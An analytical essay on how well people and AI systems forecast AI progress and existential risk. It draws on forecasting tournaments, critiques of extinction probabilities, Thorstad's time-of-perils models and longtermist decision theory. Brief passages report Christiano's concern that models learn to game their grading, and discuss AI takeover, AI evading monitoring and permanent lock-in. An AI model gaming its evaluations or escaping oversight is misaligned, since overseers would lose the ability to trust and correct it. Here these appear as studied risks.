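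Experts overestimated progress in climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, but the median expert had predicted 0.60 million and the median superforecaster 0.32 million. Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts in their own fields were almost equally accurate.

The AI results are a reason to move superforecasters' estimates of AI progress towards the experts' estimates, and perhaps beyond them. They are less direct evidence about extinction, because a forecaster might have been wrong about how soon powerful AI would arrive but right that it would be unlikely to kill everyone. The four results also reflect the same trend, so they are closer to one surprise than to four independent ones.

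The institute found no significant link between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their beliefs about long-run risk, so short-range accuracy does not show which estimate of extinction risk to trust.

Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the trend rule. Such rules work well while trends last, but a singularity would break many trends at once. The 38 questions provide little evidence about who can foresee such a break.

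More of the forecasts can be checked in 2030, including those on whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent.

### Estimates in 2026

Forecasters now expect AI to have larger effects than they did in 2025. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel to rate AI's likely importance by 2040 on a scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts gave level 9 a 24 percent chance and level 10 an 11 percent chance. Among superforecasters who had also answered nine months earlier, the level most often chosen as most likely rose from 7 to 8.

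The panel also forecast AGI, defined this time as affordable AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Both groups gave a median 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The update contains no new extinction estimate, so the 2022 figures remain the institute's most detailed.

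Some of the panel's shorter-term forecasts already look too slow. The median expert expected AI systems to first complete eight-hour software tasks 80 percent of the time in 2030. During the survey, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete tasks of about three hours at that success rate. If that task length doubled every 3.6 months, as METR's equivalent figure for a 50 percent success rate recently has, it would reach eight hours in about five months.

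Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, is far more worried about the near future. Forbes Australia reported that in November 2026 he told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

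Christiano's warning covers nearly the same years as the tournament's forecasts for 2030, in which the median superforecaster gave extinction from AI a one-in-a-million chance. The two do not directly conflict, because machines could take over without killing everyone and because Christiano did not say in that remark what probability he meant by "high". But permanent loss of human control would usually count as an existential catastrophe, and the tournament's AI questions counted it only if many people died. Christiano also had four more years of evidence, in which AI advanced faster than either group had expected.

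### The case against using such numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should give these probabilities no weight. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with past cases, a tested theory or a record of good judgement, and that all three are lacking for extinction from AI.

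Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but nothing similar to losing control of a superintelligence has ever happened. Narayanan and Kapoor reject animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and fatal accidents as comparisons. They accept that no reference class is ever simply correct, but think human extinction caused by AI is much less like past events than even the collapse of the Soviet Union was.

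A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No large asteroid has struck during recorded history, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to estimate how often large ones occur and what they would do. For AI, some people have tried to estimate how much computing power human-level intelligence requires by assuming that it needs as much as the human brain uses. That assumption is much less certain than the physics of asteroids, and it doesn't help predict whether people would keep control of AI.

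That leaves the forecaster's judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the 75th-percentile AI expert in the tournament put extinction from AI at 12 percent, at least a hundred times the 25th-percentile superforecaster's estimate. A good record on ordinary questions would not settle who was right. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1 percent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show with confidence that the other forecaster is better under a common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

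That calculation makes the general problem look worse than it is. In their example, only one event in a hundred has a true probability below 1 percent, so the second forecaster's fault rarely matters. An evaluator could look only at the events to which a forecaster gives a 1 percent chance. If none of 300 such independent events happened, the evaluator would have good reason to suspect the forecasts were exaggerated, because the chance of that would be about 5 percent if the estimates were right. Evaluators can therefore detect exaggerated forecasts of rare events when there are enough of them. The difficulty with extinction is the missing reference class, since nobody can assemble 300 similar cases.

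Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates are too high, because people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to study it, and people who fear extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Many of the tournament's experts had ties to effective altruism, which gives some support to the worry about experts. Few superforecasters had such ties, so there is less support for the worry about them.

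### Whether uncertainty favours a low number

A reader of the essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that it is small. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. That conclusion is also a claim about an unprecedented future, so their evidence against other people's forecasts applies to it too.

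Wide disagreement can raise a reasonable estimate. Suppose a person thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01 percent, 1 percent or 10 percent. The average is about 3.7 percent, well above the middle value, because the 10 percent figure contributes nearly all of it. Being unsure is therefore no reason to act as though the lowest figure were correct. The average may still be unreliable, since the person may have had no good reason to give the 10 percent figure equal weight.

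The two authors answer that the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict people's freedom. In their view, a liberal state should not impose costly rules for reasons that reasonable people can reject. This argument is about who must justify a policy, so it could be right whether the risk is high or low. How governments should choose without a probability they trust is a separate question.

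Another reader pointed out that a forecast of extinction depends on what people do to prevent it, a difficulty that affects optimists and pessimists equally. We can estimate the danger from asteroids as if nobody tried to deflect them, but there is no such starting point for AI, because companies already work on making their systems controllable in order to sell them. Two forecasters who agree about everything else might therefore give different numbers because one expects much more safety work. Asking for forecasts under several stated policies would help separate this disagreement from others.

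### An attempt to find comparable cases

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff tried to supply the missing reference classes by collecting cases that resemble the arrival of superhuman AI in some respect and counting how often they ended badly. His estimates of the chance that AGI would cause human extinction by 2070 ranged from one in 10,000 to one in six, depending on how he combined the cases.

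The highest figures come from comparing AI with a newly capable species. Many large animals died out soon after humans arrived, and in one of the cases used, 67 percent of species were lost. The ordinary average for these cases is 6.69 percent, but the geometric average, which gives less weight to high values, is 0.524 percent. The average for known threats to humanity, such as asteroids and engineered diseases, is about 0.005 percent.

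Past inventions are another class. Many people have feared new technologies, and none has yet caused human extinction. To avoid concluding that the risk is exactly zero, Freitas-Groff used a standard statistical starting assumption. After n threatening inventions without an extinction, it puts the chance for the next one at

0.5 / (n + 1)

The result is about 6 percent with seven inventions and about 0.6 percent with 80. These figures are close to the ends of his range for this class, so the estimate depends heavily on whether someone counts broad categories of invention or individual ones. The record of inventions also has the same selection bias as humanity's survival record.

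Critics call this sort of dispute "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep answering with a comparison that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some comparisons are better than others, and that the exercise shows which ones a high or low estimate must rely on. He is right that this makes the disagreement clearer. Someone who fears AI because humans wiped out other species can argue about whether AI resembles a species, which is more productive than comparing hunches.

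A sceptic could reject the exercise's extinction estimates. The highest is more than 1,600 times the lowest, and Freitas-Groff describes the exercise as a rough starting point that depends on many subjective choices. It more consistently suggests that AGI is much more likely to take control of resources than to cause extinction. His estimates of the share it would control range from 5 to 60 percent. For existential risk in the broad sense, AGI's control of resources may matter more than the extinction figure, although people could also hand over resources willingly and benefit.

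### How asking experts compares with other methods

Forecasts of AI risk have long rested on opinion. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 66 sources, and 45 percent of them relied at least partly on opinion without direct reference to data, a model or an analytical argument. That included every source on AI. The review rated ten methods informally, including these:

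| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doomsday argument and similar reasoning | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation from past events | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Bayesian networks | Medium to high | High | Low | Medium |
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Average of a survey | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
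| Opinions weighted by past accuracy | Low to medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured discussion among experts | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

A Bayesian network is a diagram of possible causes and effects, with a probability for each effect given its causes. It makes assumptions visible and easy to update, but when evidence is sparse, the result depends heavily on the probabilities people start with. Prediction markets let people bet on outcomes, but as Bostrom points out, nobody could collect the winnings from a bet on extinction.

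Beard and colleagues wanted researchers to use structured discussion more. One established form is the Delphi technique, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of one another's reasons, and revise their estimates over several rounds. The persuasion tournament, a large experiment two years later, took a similar approach. It produced detailed explanations that anyone can examine, but not the hoped-for agreement.

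Estimates of better-studied dangers can also differ enormously. The review describes two estimates of the risk that laboratory research on influenza would start a global pandemic. Both used the same simple two-step model, a laboratory infection followed by a failure to contain it, but they differed by a factor of more than ten million. Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint therefore applies to dangers other than AI. A government that refused to consider any danger with widely differing estimates would have to ignore some that are plainly real.

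Beard and colleagues recommend following the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose scientists report how likely an outcome is and, separately, how confident they are in that judgement. A forecaster could then report a 3 percent chance of extinction from AI with very low confidence. This would tell readers how easily new evidence might change the estimate, though it would not make the estimate more accurate.

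### Accuracy over decades

Very few long-range forecasts are precise enough to check. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How feasible is long-range forecasting?*, looked for evidence about forecasts covering ten years or more and found it hard to learn much from past ones. Forecasters had rarely stated their confidence in numbers and often had little incentive to be accurate. Muehlhauser also had no simple rule to compare most of the forecasts with, so he could not tell whether the questions were easy. Writers who defend or attack long-range forecasting usually pick a few famous successes or failures, which are weak evidence about the rest.

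The best direct test of long-range forecasting comes from Tetlock, who in 1988 and 1997 asked specialists and generalists for probabilities over 5, 10 and 25 years. The last outcomes were known in 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) found that specialists were better at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting border changes. Accuracy fell as forecasts looked further ahead, and it fell faster for border changes, where expertise had not helped in the short run.

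So some knowledge can remain useful for forecasting 25 years ahead, but Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance. They also left out events that happened in fewer than 5 percent of cases over 25 years, because anyone could look skilled by predicting that such events would not happen. That rule excludes extinction, and no singularity occurred during the period.

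They also rescored the forecasts against events that nearly happened or might have happened. The specialists' advantage grew when the researchers assumed that Iran had acquired nuclear weapons before 2022, and disappeared when they assumed that there had been a nuclear war. A single event can therefore change which group looks more accurate. Survivors can only score extinction forecasts in worlds where extinction did not happen, so people who gave low numbers will look better than people who gave high ones, whatever the true risk was.

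Even good forecasters can go wrong when they extend a risk over time. If a war has a 1 percent chance of starting each year, independently of other years, the chance of at least one in a century is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63.4%

Tetlock and colleagues describe two tempting shortcuts for estimating the total risk over a century when the yearly risk averages 1 percent. Adding the yearly risks gives 100 percent, and averaging them gives 1 percent. Earlier experiments have repeatedly found that people underestimate how quickly risk accumulates. This error could badly distort a forecast of survival over a thousand years, even if the yearly figure were right.

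To avoid waiting decades for results, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) propose in *Save 2050* a worldwide system in which people and AI models register forecasts to 2050 and receive interim scores, based on early indicators and on comparisons with other forecasters. They would label these scores provisional, which is sensible because an early indicator helps only if it is connected to the final outcome. Worried and unworried participants in the persuasion tournament disagreed on few short-range questions.

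### AI forecasters

AI systems went from clearly worse than human forecasters to competitive with them in about two years. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test on questions whose answers nobody yet knew, and superforecasters significantly outperformed the best models. By October 2025 models had passed the median member of the public and were closing in on superforecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of 11 analyses, reports Brier scores of 0.101 for GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for superforecasters. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better.

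Early in 2026, Good Judgment complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that journalists were drawing stronger conclusions than the evidence allowed. The company, which thinks people and AI should work together, sells superforecasters' predictions. That commercial interest does not make it wrong, but results later that year strengthened the case for AI.

The Metaculus Cup is a forecasting contest open to people and machines. In its spring 2026 round, a system using Claude 4.5 Sonnet came 33rd of 1,130. AFP reported in October that AI systems had taken the top two places in September, the first win for an AI. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) reports a separate comparison of ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems, on questions from May to August. The professionals' combined forecasts led by 0.26 points per question,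 a statistical tie, compared with 20 points in spring 2025.

A forecaster can match the best people and still be unreliable, since two forecasters who know nothing about a subject may also tie. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that even a perfect score means little on questions as easy as whether the sun will rise, so contests can only rank forecasters against one another.

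Skill at short-range forecasting should help with some parts of a survival forecast. An AI system could estimate how soon models will automate AI research, or whether they will evade monitoring in the coming year, and people could check its answers quickly. If foresight depends on knowledge, such systems may also be able to forecast further ahead than people can. But survival also depends on what happens after machines become much more capable than people, and no contest has tested forecasts of that period. In the persuasion tournament, forecasters' accuracy was unrelated to their views on extinction, so short-range skill may not carry over.

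Agreement among AI forecasters may be less informative than agreement among human forecasters. Many AI systems use the same few underlying models and learn from similar text, so several can make the same mistake. Training also shapes their answers about dangers from AI, which makes it hard to tell whether an answer is a considered estimate or a learned response.

Researchers could test an AI's longer-range forecasting skill without waiting decades for the results. They could train a model only on text written before, say, 1990 and ask it about the next 30 years, though keeping later knowledge out of the training data is difficult. Success would be good evidence that AI can forecast over decades, but people remained in charge throughout that period, so the result might not hold after a singularity.

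## What unreliable forecasts imply for reducing existential risk

Governments, companies and donors have to decide how much to do about existential risk even if nobody can give them a probability they trust. The unreliability of long-range forecasts isn't enough to justify either of two conclusions that people who distrust them draw. Some conclude that we should forget the far future and work on problems we understand, while others conclude that we should be extra careful because we don't know what we might lose.

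### Whether scepticism removes the reason to act

Bostrom argued in 1998 that if the world after a singularity were completely unpredictable, we would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well. We have a reason to choose one action over another only if we expect it to lead to a better result. If nobody can anticipate how present actions would affect that world, careful preparation and total recklessness are equally sensible ways of influencing it.

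The same argument applies to people who want to prevent a singularity because it is unpredictable. A woman who is content with her life may sensibly refuse to swap it for whatever is in a sealed box, but only because she expects most of its possible contents to be worse. That expectation is a crude forecast. If she had no expectations at all, she would have no reason to refuse the box or to accept it.

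This does not refute the unpredictability thesis, since we might have no reasons of this kind. But even someone who accepts the thesis has ordinary reasons to prevent a catastrophe on the way to superintelligence. An arms race that ended in extinction would kill more than eight billion people alive today, and the reason to prevent those deaths does not depend on forecasts of the distant future.

A sceptic might doubt that we can predict what survivors' lives would be like, or whether anyone would survive. People often act without knowing what a life will be like. Parents vaccinate a baby with almost no idea what she will be doing at fifty, because they know the vaccine makes her more likely to reach fifty and they expect her life to be worth living. If they had no idea whether vaccines save children or kill them, they would not have this reason to vaccinate her. Scepticism about predicting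 survival therefore weakens the case for acting much more than scepticism about predicting daily life after a singularity, and most of Vinge's argument supports only scepticism about daily life.

Not knowing what survivors' lives would be like can still matter if those lives might be terrible. Suppose a policy raises humanity's chance of survival from 50 to 60 percent, and the survivors' future is worth 100 if it is good and −100 if it is terrible. If survivors have an 80 percent chance of a good future, survival is worth 60 on average, and the policy adds a tenth of that, or 6. If good and terrible futures are equally likely, the policy adds nothing to the expected value of the far future, even though it reduces the chance of extinction.

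Bostrom later argued in *The Future of Humanity* that predictability is a matter of degree, varies by subject, and need not decline the further ahead we look. For example, we may not know where a traveller will be one hour into her journey but still expect her to have arrived after five.

Bostrom was partly answering Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz, who had written that preparing for the future does not require accurate prediction. They recommended learning from experience, paying close attention to the present, and building resilient institutions. Bostrom replied that all this advice relies on prediction, because lessons from the past help only if they will still apply, and building resilient institutions requires predicting which ones will be resilient. He was right, but these predictions can be far less detailed than the ones Crow and Sarewitz wanted to avoid. For example, a country can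 prepare for a bad harvest by storing food, even if it can't predict what will cause one.

### What one safe century is worth

Even someone who knows exactly how much a policy reduces the risk this century cannot say how much the policy is worth without a view of what comes afterwards. Thorstad demonstrates this in *High risk, low reward*, starting from a simple model that Ord developed. Every century of human existence has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is

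v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

With an existential risk of 20 percent per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries, compared with 999 centuries if the risk is 0.1 percent.

Now suppose we could remove all of this century's risk but none of the later risk. The chance of getting through this century would rise by r, and getting through is worth this century plus everything after it. The gain is therefore

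r × (v + v(1 − r)/r) = v

Eliminating this century's risk is worth one century's value, whatever the level of risk. If the risk is 2 percent per century instead of 20 percent, there is a tenth as much risk to remove, but surviving the century is worth ten times as much because humanity can expect a longer future, so the two effects cancel exactly.

The result is very different if humanity is in a time of perils, meaning that existential risk is high now and will become very low if we get through the present period. If the risk is 20 percent this century and 1 in 10,000 per century afterwards, the later future is worth 9,999v. Removing this century's risk then gains

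0.2 × (v + 9,999v) = 2,000v

The table gives the gain, in centuries' worth of value, from removing all of this century's risk. It uses Thorstad's formula and assumes a risk of 20 percent per century throughout the perilous period.

| Later risk per century | Perils last 1 century | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 20 | 8.8 | 3.6 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
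| 1 in 1,000 | 200 | 83 | 28 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2,000 | 820 | 269 | 30 | 1.0 |

A time of perils that lasts 50 centuries is hardly better than one that never ends, because humanity would almost certainly die out before reaching safety. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20 percent chance of dying every day. The first faces this risk only for the weekend and will have a long and happy life if they survive, while the second faces it for a year. The first should do a great deal to survive the weekend, but the second will almost certainly die before the year is over and would do better to enjoy the time left.

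Thorstad also tried other assumptions that make reducing risk more valuable. If the value of each century grows with the square of the number of centuries that have passed, and the risk is 20 percent per century, removing a tenth of this century's risk is still worth less than five times the value of the present century. Even cutting the risk in every future century by 90 percent would gain only 45 centuries of value. So people who think extinction is very likely and will stay that likely have a weaker case for preventing it than they might suppose.

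The same action this century could be worth one century or 2,000 centuries, depending on the level of risk after a singularity, which nobody has seen. We can act without first settling what that level will be. Someone who gives the most favourable case in the table a 1 percent chance, and otherwise expects a constant 20 percent risk, should value the action at about 21 centuries, nearly all of it from the unlikely case. To value it at about one century, she would have to be almost certain that risk will stay high, which is a confident forecast about the far future.

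### Whether superintelligence would end the time of perils

The phrase "time of perils" comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined many planets on which technology gives a civilisation the power to destroy itself. Some civilisations learn to limit what people may do and survive, while others perish. Many people who worry about AI expect a superintelligence to provide that safety. It could detect engineered diseases early, enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction, and block other AI systems that threatened people. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that with artificial general intelligence, an institution could pursue its agenda for at least millions of years. This is mostly a claim about what is feasible, not what is likely, and such an institution could be a permanent tyranny.

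The kind of danger involved also lends the idea some support. If most of the present risk comes from the chance that the first superintelligence will be hostile, humanity faces that risk only once, whereas an asteroid could strike in any century.

Nielsen (2025), the physicist who answered Vinge in 1998, argues in *ASI existential risk* that well-behaved machines might not be enough, because the basic danger is the power that superintelligence confers and the way it makes dangerous technologies easier to create. A machine that faithfully helped its users could still help one of them build a weapon. In that case, superintelligence would end the time of perils only if somebody also controlled what people could do with it, and such control might be dangerous too.

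Thorstad sets aside the argument from AI as too complicated for one paper. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, though, he doubts that self-improving machines will quickly become far more intelligent than people. If he is right, superintelligence might arrive too late to make the perilous period short. AI progress since he wrote has made an early arrival more likely, but it has not shown that the risk would fall afterwards.

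Thorstad examines three other reasons for expecting risk to fall, one of which is that humanity will become wiser. He objects that this lacks detail, and tests it on unity, one of the virtues Ord hopes humanity will acquire. If the people of a country with 5 percent of the world's population came to care about everyone equally, they would consider the safety of twenty times as many people as before. For India or China, which each have more than 15 percent, the increase would be less than sevenfold. Such increases would help, but reducing the risk from 20 percent to 1 in 10,000 requires a two-thousandfold drop.

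Another reason comes from an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which consumption creates risk and spending on safety reduces it. As people get richer, an extra unit of consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend more of their income on safety. Under some conditions, risk rises for a while and then falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but objects that AI and engineered diseases become more dangerous because technology improves, not because people consume more. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a system for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could deflect them towards it. And each country has an incentive to leave the expense of safety to others, so actual spending may be far below the optimal level in the model.

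The last reason to expect a short time of perils is that people will settle other planets. This would protect humanity well against natural disasters, but Ord puts the existential risk from natural causes over the next century at about 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 6 for all existential risk. Thorstad doubts that a superintelligence in control of all life on Earth would find itself "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists". Distant star systems might be safer, but reaching them would take far too long for the time of perils to be short.

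These objections show that a large fall in risk needs explaining, but so does a constant risk. A reader of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, an online summary of Thorstad's argument, pointed out that even a constant risk of 1 in 10,000 per century would leave essentially no chance of surviving ten billion years. The reader found this absurd for a civilisation trying hard to survive, since engineers routinely make aeroplanes and rockets thousands of times less likely to fail.

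Another reader argued that anyone who accepts that risk was low for most of history and is high now has already accepted the surprising part. The reader thought a later fall would add little surprise, since people who catch a dangerous disease or survive a shooting usually return to near their earlier level of risk. Someone replied that risk might also oscillate over long periods or change only in rare jumps, and that both patterns make continued danger more likely. The reader conceded that overlooking oscillation was a fairly large mistake. The exchange gives no good reason to be nearly certain that risk will fall or that it will stay high. The comparison with recovered patients is also biased, because it leaves out those who died.

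### Events that cancel our influence

Longtermism is the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on how our actions might affect the very distant future. The obvious objection is that we cannot predict those effects. Tarsney quantified this objection in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*. He compared spending a million dollars on public health in poor countries, which he estimated would provide 10,000 years of healthy life, with spending it on making human extinction slightly less likely.

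In his model, the benefit of surviving the next thousand years lasts until some later event cancels it. A war in the year 50,000 could destroy the civilisation we had saved. Alternatively, if we had died out, another intelligent species could evolve on Earth or arrive from elsewhere and take our place. After either kind of event, it no longer matters whether humanity survived the first thousand years. If such events happen at a rate r per year, the chance that none has happened after t years is exp(−rt). The expected value of the spending is therefore

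p × ∫ V(t) exp(−rt) dt

Here p is the increase in the chance of surviving the first thousand years, and V(t) is the value that civilisation produces each year after that.

Tarsney deliberately chose a low figure for p. He assumed that if everyone on Earth worked on nothing else for a thousand years, they would raise the chance of survival by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about 20,000 of those roughly 10 quadrillion hours of work, which gives a p of 2 in 100 trillion.

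If people stay on Earth and together live six billion healthy years annually, spending on preventing extinction is worth an average of 0.00012 healthy years for each year that civilisation lasts. At that rate, it would take about 83 million years to match the public health programme, so preventing extinction does more good than that programme only if cancelling events are rarer than once in that period. If people spread through the galaxy at a tenth of the speed of light, cancelling events need only be rarer than about once in 7,400 years.

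These thresholds depend heavily on the cautious assumptions. If a million dollars could lower the risk by 1 in 10 billion, and civilisation in the solar system produced a hundred times as much value as today, preventing extinction would be the better choice even if a cancelling event occurred about every 170 years.

Uncertainty about the rate also strengthens the case for preventing extinction. Suppose there is only a one-in-a-thousand chance that people will settle the galaxy and, if they do, a one-in-a-thousand chance that cancelling events will be rarer than one in a million years. Tarsney found that this one-in-a-million combination is enough to make the spending about 47 times as valuable as the public health programme. He was uneasy about the result because nearly all the value comes from very unlikely possibilities. Many people think it is fanatical to let tiny chances of enormous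 benefits outweigh everything else, though philosophers disagree about how to avoid it. The probabilities are also hard to defend. Tarsney assumed that, if people settle the galaxy, there is a one-in-a-million chance that they will surround stars with computers that run vast numbers of happy minds. A reviewer of his paper suggested that the right figure might be as low as 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

The model does help people choose among long-term projects. A singularity could cancel the effects of many things people do now, such as reforming a parliament or starting a charity, because superintelligent machines might soon undo the result or achieve the same thing anyway. Extinction is much harder to reverse, so preventing it is more likely to make a lasting difference. But if Forethought is right that AI could stabilise institutions for millions of years, reforms in place when that happens might last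 that long too.

### Acting without clear probabilities

In 1903 the philosopher G. E. Moore wrote that no reasonable person would rely on "any forecast that went beyond a few centuries at most". He thought we act rationally if we secure good results for a few years or even days. His advice is sensible if the distant effects of our choices cancel out on average. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves explains when we can expect this.

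Greaves calls one kind of ignorance simple cluelessness. For example, a man who helps a stranger across the road delays her by a few seconds, which might change whom she meets, which children are born, and eventually whether a dictator comes to power. But not helping her could have similar effects, and he has no reason to think either choice more likely to produce the dictator, so he can ignore these effects and help her.

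Complex cluelessness arises when there are specific reasons for and against an action and no clear way to weigh them. For example, research on aligning AI might prevent a disaster by making machines safer, but Nielsen argues that much of it speeds progress towards dangerous capabilities, however good the researchers' intentions. These effects aren't symmetric, so we can't assume that they cancel out.

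One response is to use imprecise probabilities, which means keeping a range of reasonable estimates instead of settling on one. Suppose safety research would lower the risk of extinction by 1 to 3 percentage points, but might also speed up AI, raising the risk by 0 to 2 points. Its net effect on the chance of survival is then between −1 and +3 points. Suppose also that shelters and food stores would raise the chance of survival by 0.2 to 0.6 points, and that we can afford either these or the research, but not both.

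| Option | Lowest estimate | Middle estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shelters and food stores | +0.2 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| Safety research | −1 | +1 | +3 |

Someone who uses the middle estimates should choose research, while someone who wants the best result under the most pessimistic estimates should choose shelters. A more permissive rule rejects an option only if some alternative is better under every reasonable estimate. This rules out doing nothing, because shelters are always better, but allows either research or shelters. So imprecise estimates do not automatically favour inaction, and people who agree on all the figures can still choose differently.

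Critics of imprecise probabilities say that people who use them can pass up a sure gain. The philosopher Adam Elga gives the example of someone who is offered two bets, one right after the other. The first loses $10 if some claim is true and wins $15 if it is false, while the second does the reverse. Anyone who takes both is sure to gain $5. A person whose probability for the claim ranges from 10 to 80 percent could consider each bet optional and turn both down. She can avoid this by planning for the two bets together, but that is much harder with policies that governments adopt decades apart.

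The permissive rule also gives less guidance as the ranges widen. Mogensen has argued that someone who cares about the whole future and uses imprecise probabilities may be unable to say that giving to a malaria charity is better than giving to one that grants wishes to sick children. If shelters could also do either good or harm in the long run, the rule would no longer forbid doing nothing.

### Outcomes nobody has thought of

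Unawareness means that a decision-maker has not conceived of some of the possible outcomes. It differs from assigning an outcome a wide range of probabilities, because she has nothing definite to assign a probability to. Joe Roussos raises this problem in *Unawareness for Longtermists*. Longtermists' calculations normally require a list of possible outcomes, and nobody could write a complete list of what might happen over millions of years.

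She could add an entry for "something else", as Bostrom did in his catalogue of extinction scenarios. To compare two actions, however, she would also need to know how much better one of them would do if something else happened. Suppose the outcomes she can think of favour an action by 10 units, and she gives the others a 20 percent chance. If in those cases the action could be anything from 100 units better to 100 units worse, its overall advantage is anywhere from

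0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12

to

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 100 = 28

She cannot tell whether the action is better or worse unless she has grounds for narrowing that range.

In *The challenge of unawareness for impartial altruist action guidance* (2025), Anthony DiGiovanni argues that we are unaware of so much that it is indeterminate whether our actions improve the future as a whole, even on average. If he is right, the aim of doing the most good for everyone, now and in the future, would give people no guidance. They could still have other reasons to act, such as duties to the people around them.

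We have some evidence about how people fare when they are unaware of important outcomes. Doctors who vaccinated against smallpox in 1800 could not have conceived of antibiotics, nuclear weapons or AI, but most people today think they did the right thing. That makes it less plausible that unawareness always undermines judgement. DiGiovanni could answer that two centuries is a tiny part of the future he has in mind, and that better health may have sped up the technologies that now threaten us. That answer is hard to rebut, because judging vaccination by its effects so far leaves out most of the future.

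Avoiding extinction also leaves survivors who can discover outcomes we have missed and respond to them. This makes survival more valuable if they are likely to use what they learn well, but not if they are just as likely to use it badly, or if the first superintelligence permanently determines the future before they have learned much.

DiGiovanni's argument also does not apply to reasons for reducing existential risk that concern people now alive. A parent can want her children to survive the next thirty years without estimating the value of the next million years. Someone persuaded by his argument could therefore support many of the same precautions as a longtermist, though perhaps not regardless of the sacrifice required.

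### Aiming for an acceptable outcome

Bostrom proposed a simpler rule of thumb in the 2002 paper that introduced the concept of existential risk. The rule, now known as maxipok, is to maximise the chance of an acceptable outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

Maxipok lets us avoid some of the hardest forecasts. We don't have to compare the value of a galaxy full of digital minds with that of a small, contented population on Earth. People with very different hopes can also agree on it. Rival governments that disagree about the ideal future might still agree to avoid actions that could kill everyone.

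But maxipok needs estimates of how actions change the chance of catastrophe. The figures in the example of shelters and research were already changes in the chance of survival, so maxipok would not settle that choice. The rule also needs a clear line between acceptable and unacceptable outcomes. The line is fairly clear for extinction, though it depends on whether machine successors count as survivors. It is much less clear for the permanent loss of humanity's potential, because people disagree about what that potential is.

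Treating all acceptable outcomes as equal can also lead to bad choices. Suppose a policy raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 90 to 91 percent, but halves the value of the future that follows, from 100 to 50. Someone following maxipok would choose the policy, even though it lowers the expected value of the future from 90 to 45.5. The rule works best when acceptable futures are similar in value, or when we have no idea how our actions affect which one we get. Both conditions might fail after a singularity that fixed the world's institutions for a very long time.

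### Leaving the choice to people who know more

If our forecasts are poor now but will improve, it may be best to delay irreversible decisions. Forethought's *Better Futures* lists slowing the intelligence explosion as one way to keep humanity's options open. Expecting to learn more can help us make a better decision, even though it does not improve today's estimate of survival.

Suppose people think that building a superintelligence is equally likely to give humanity a 90 percent or a 10 percent chance of long-run survival. If they build it now, the overall chance is 50 percent. If they never build it, other dangers leave a 60 percent chance. But if they could first find out which case they were in, they would build it only in the favourable one, and the chance would be

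0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 60% = 75%

Delay is therefore worth up to 15 percentage points more than the better of the two fixed choices. This assumes that people can discover the answer without building the machine and will act on it. So even the case for waiting depends on predictions, as Bostrom said of flexible plans in general. People who live closer to a singularity may be able to forecast further past it, but if progress is speeding up, they may gain only a little foresight and have less time to use it.

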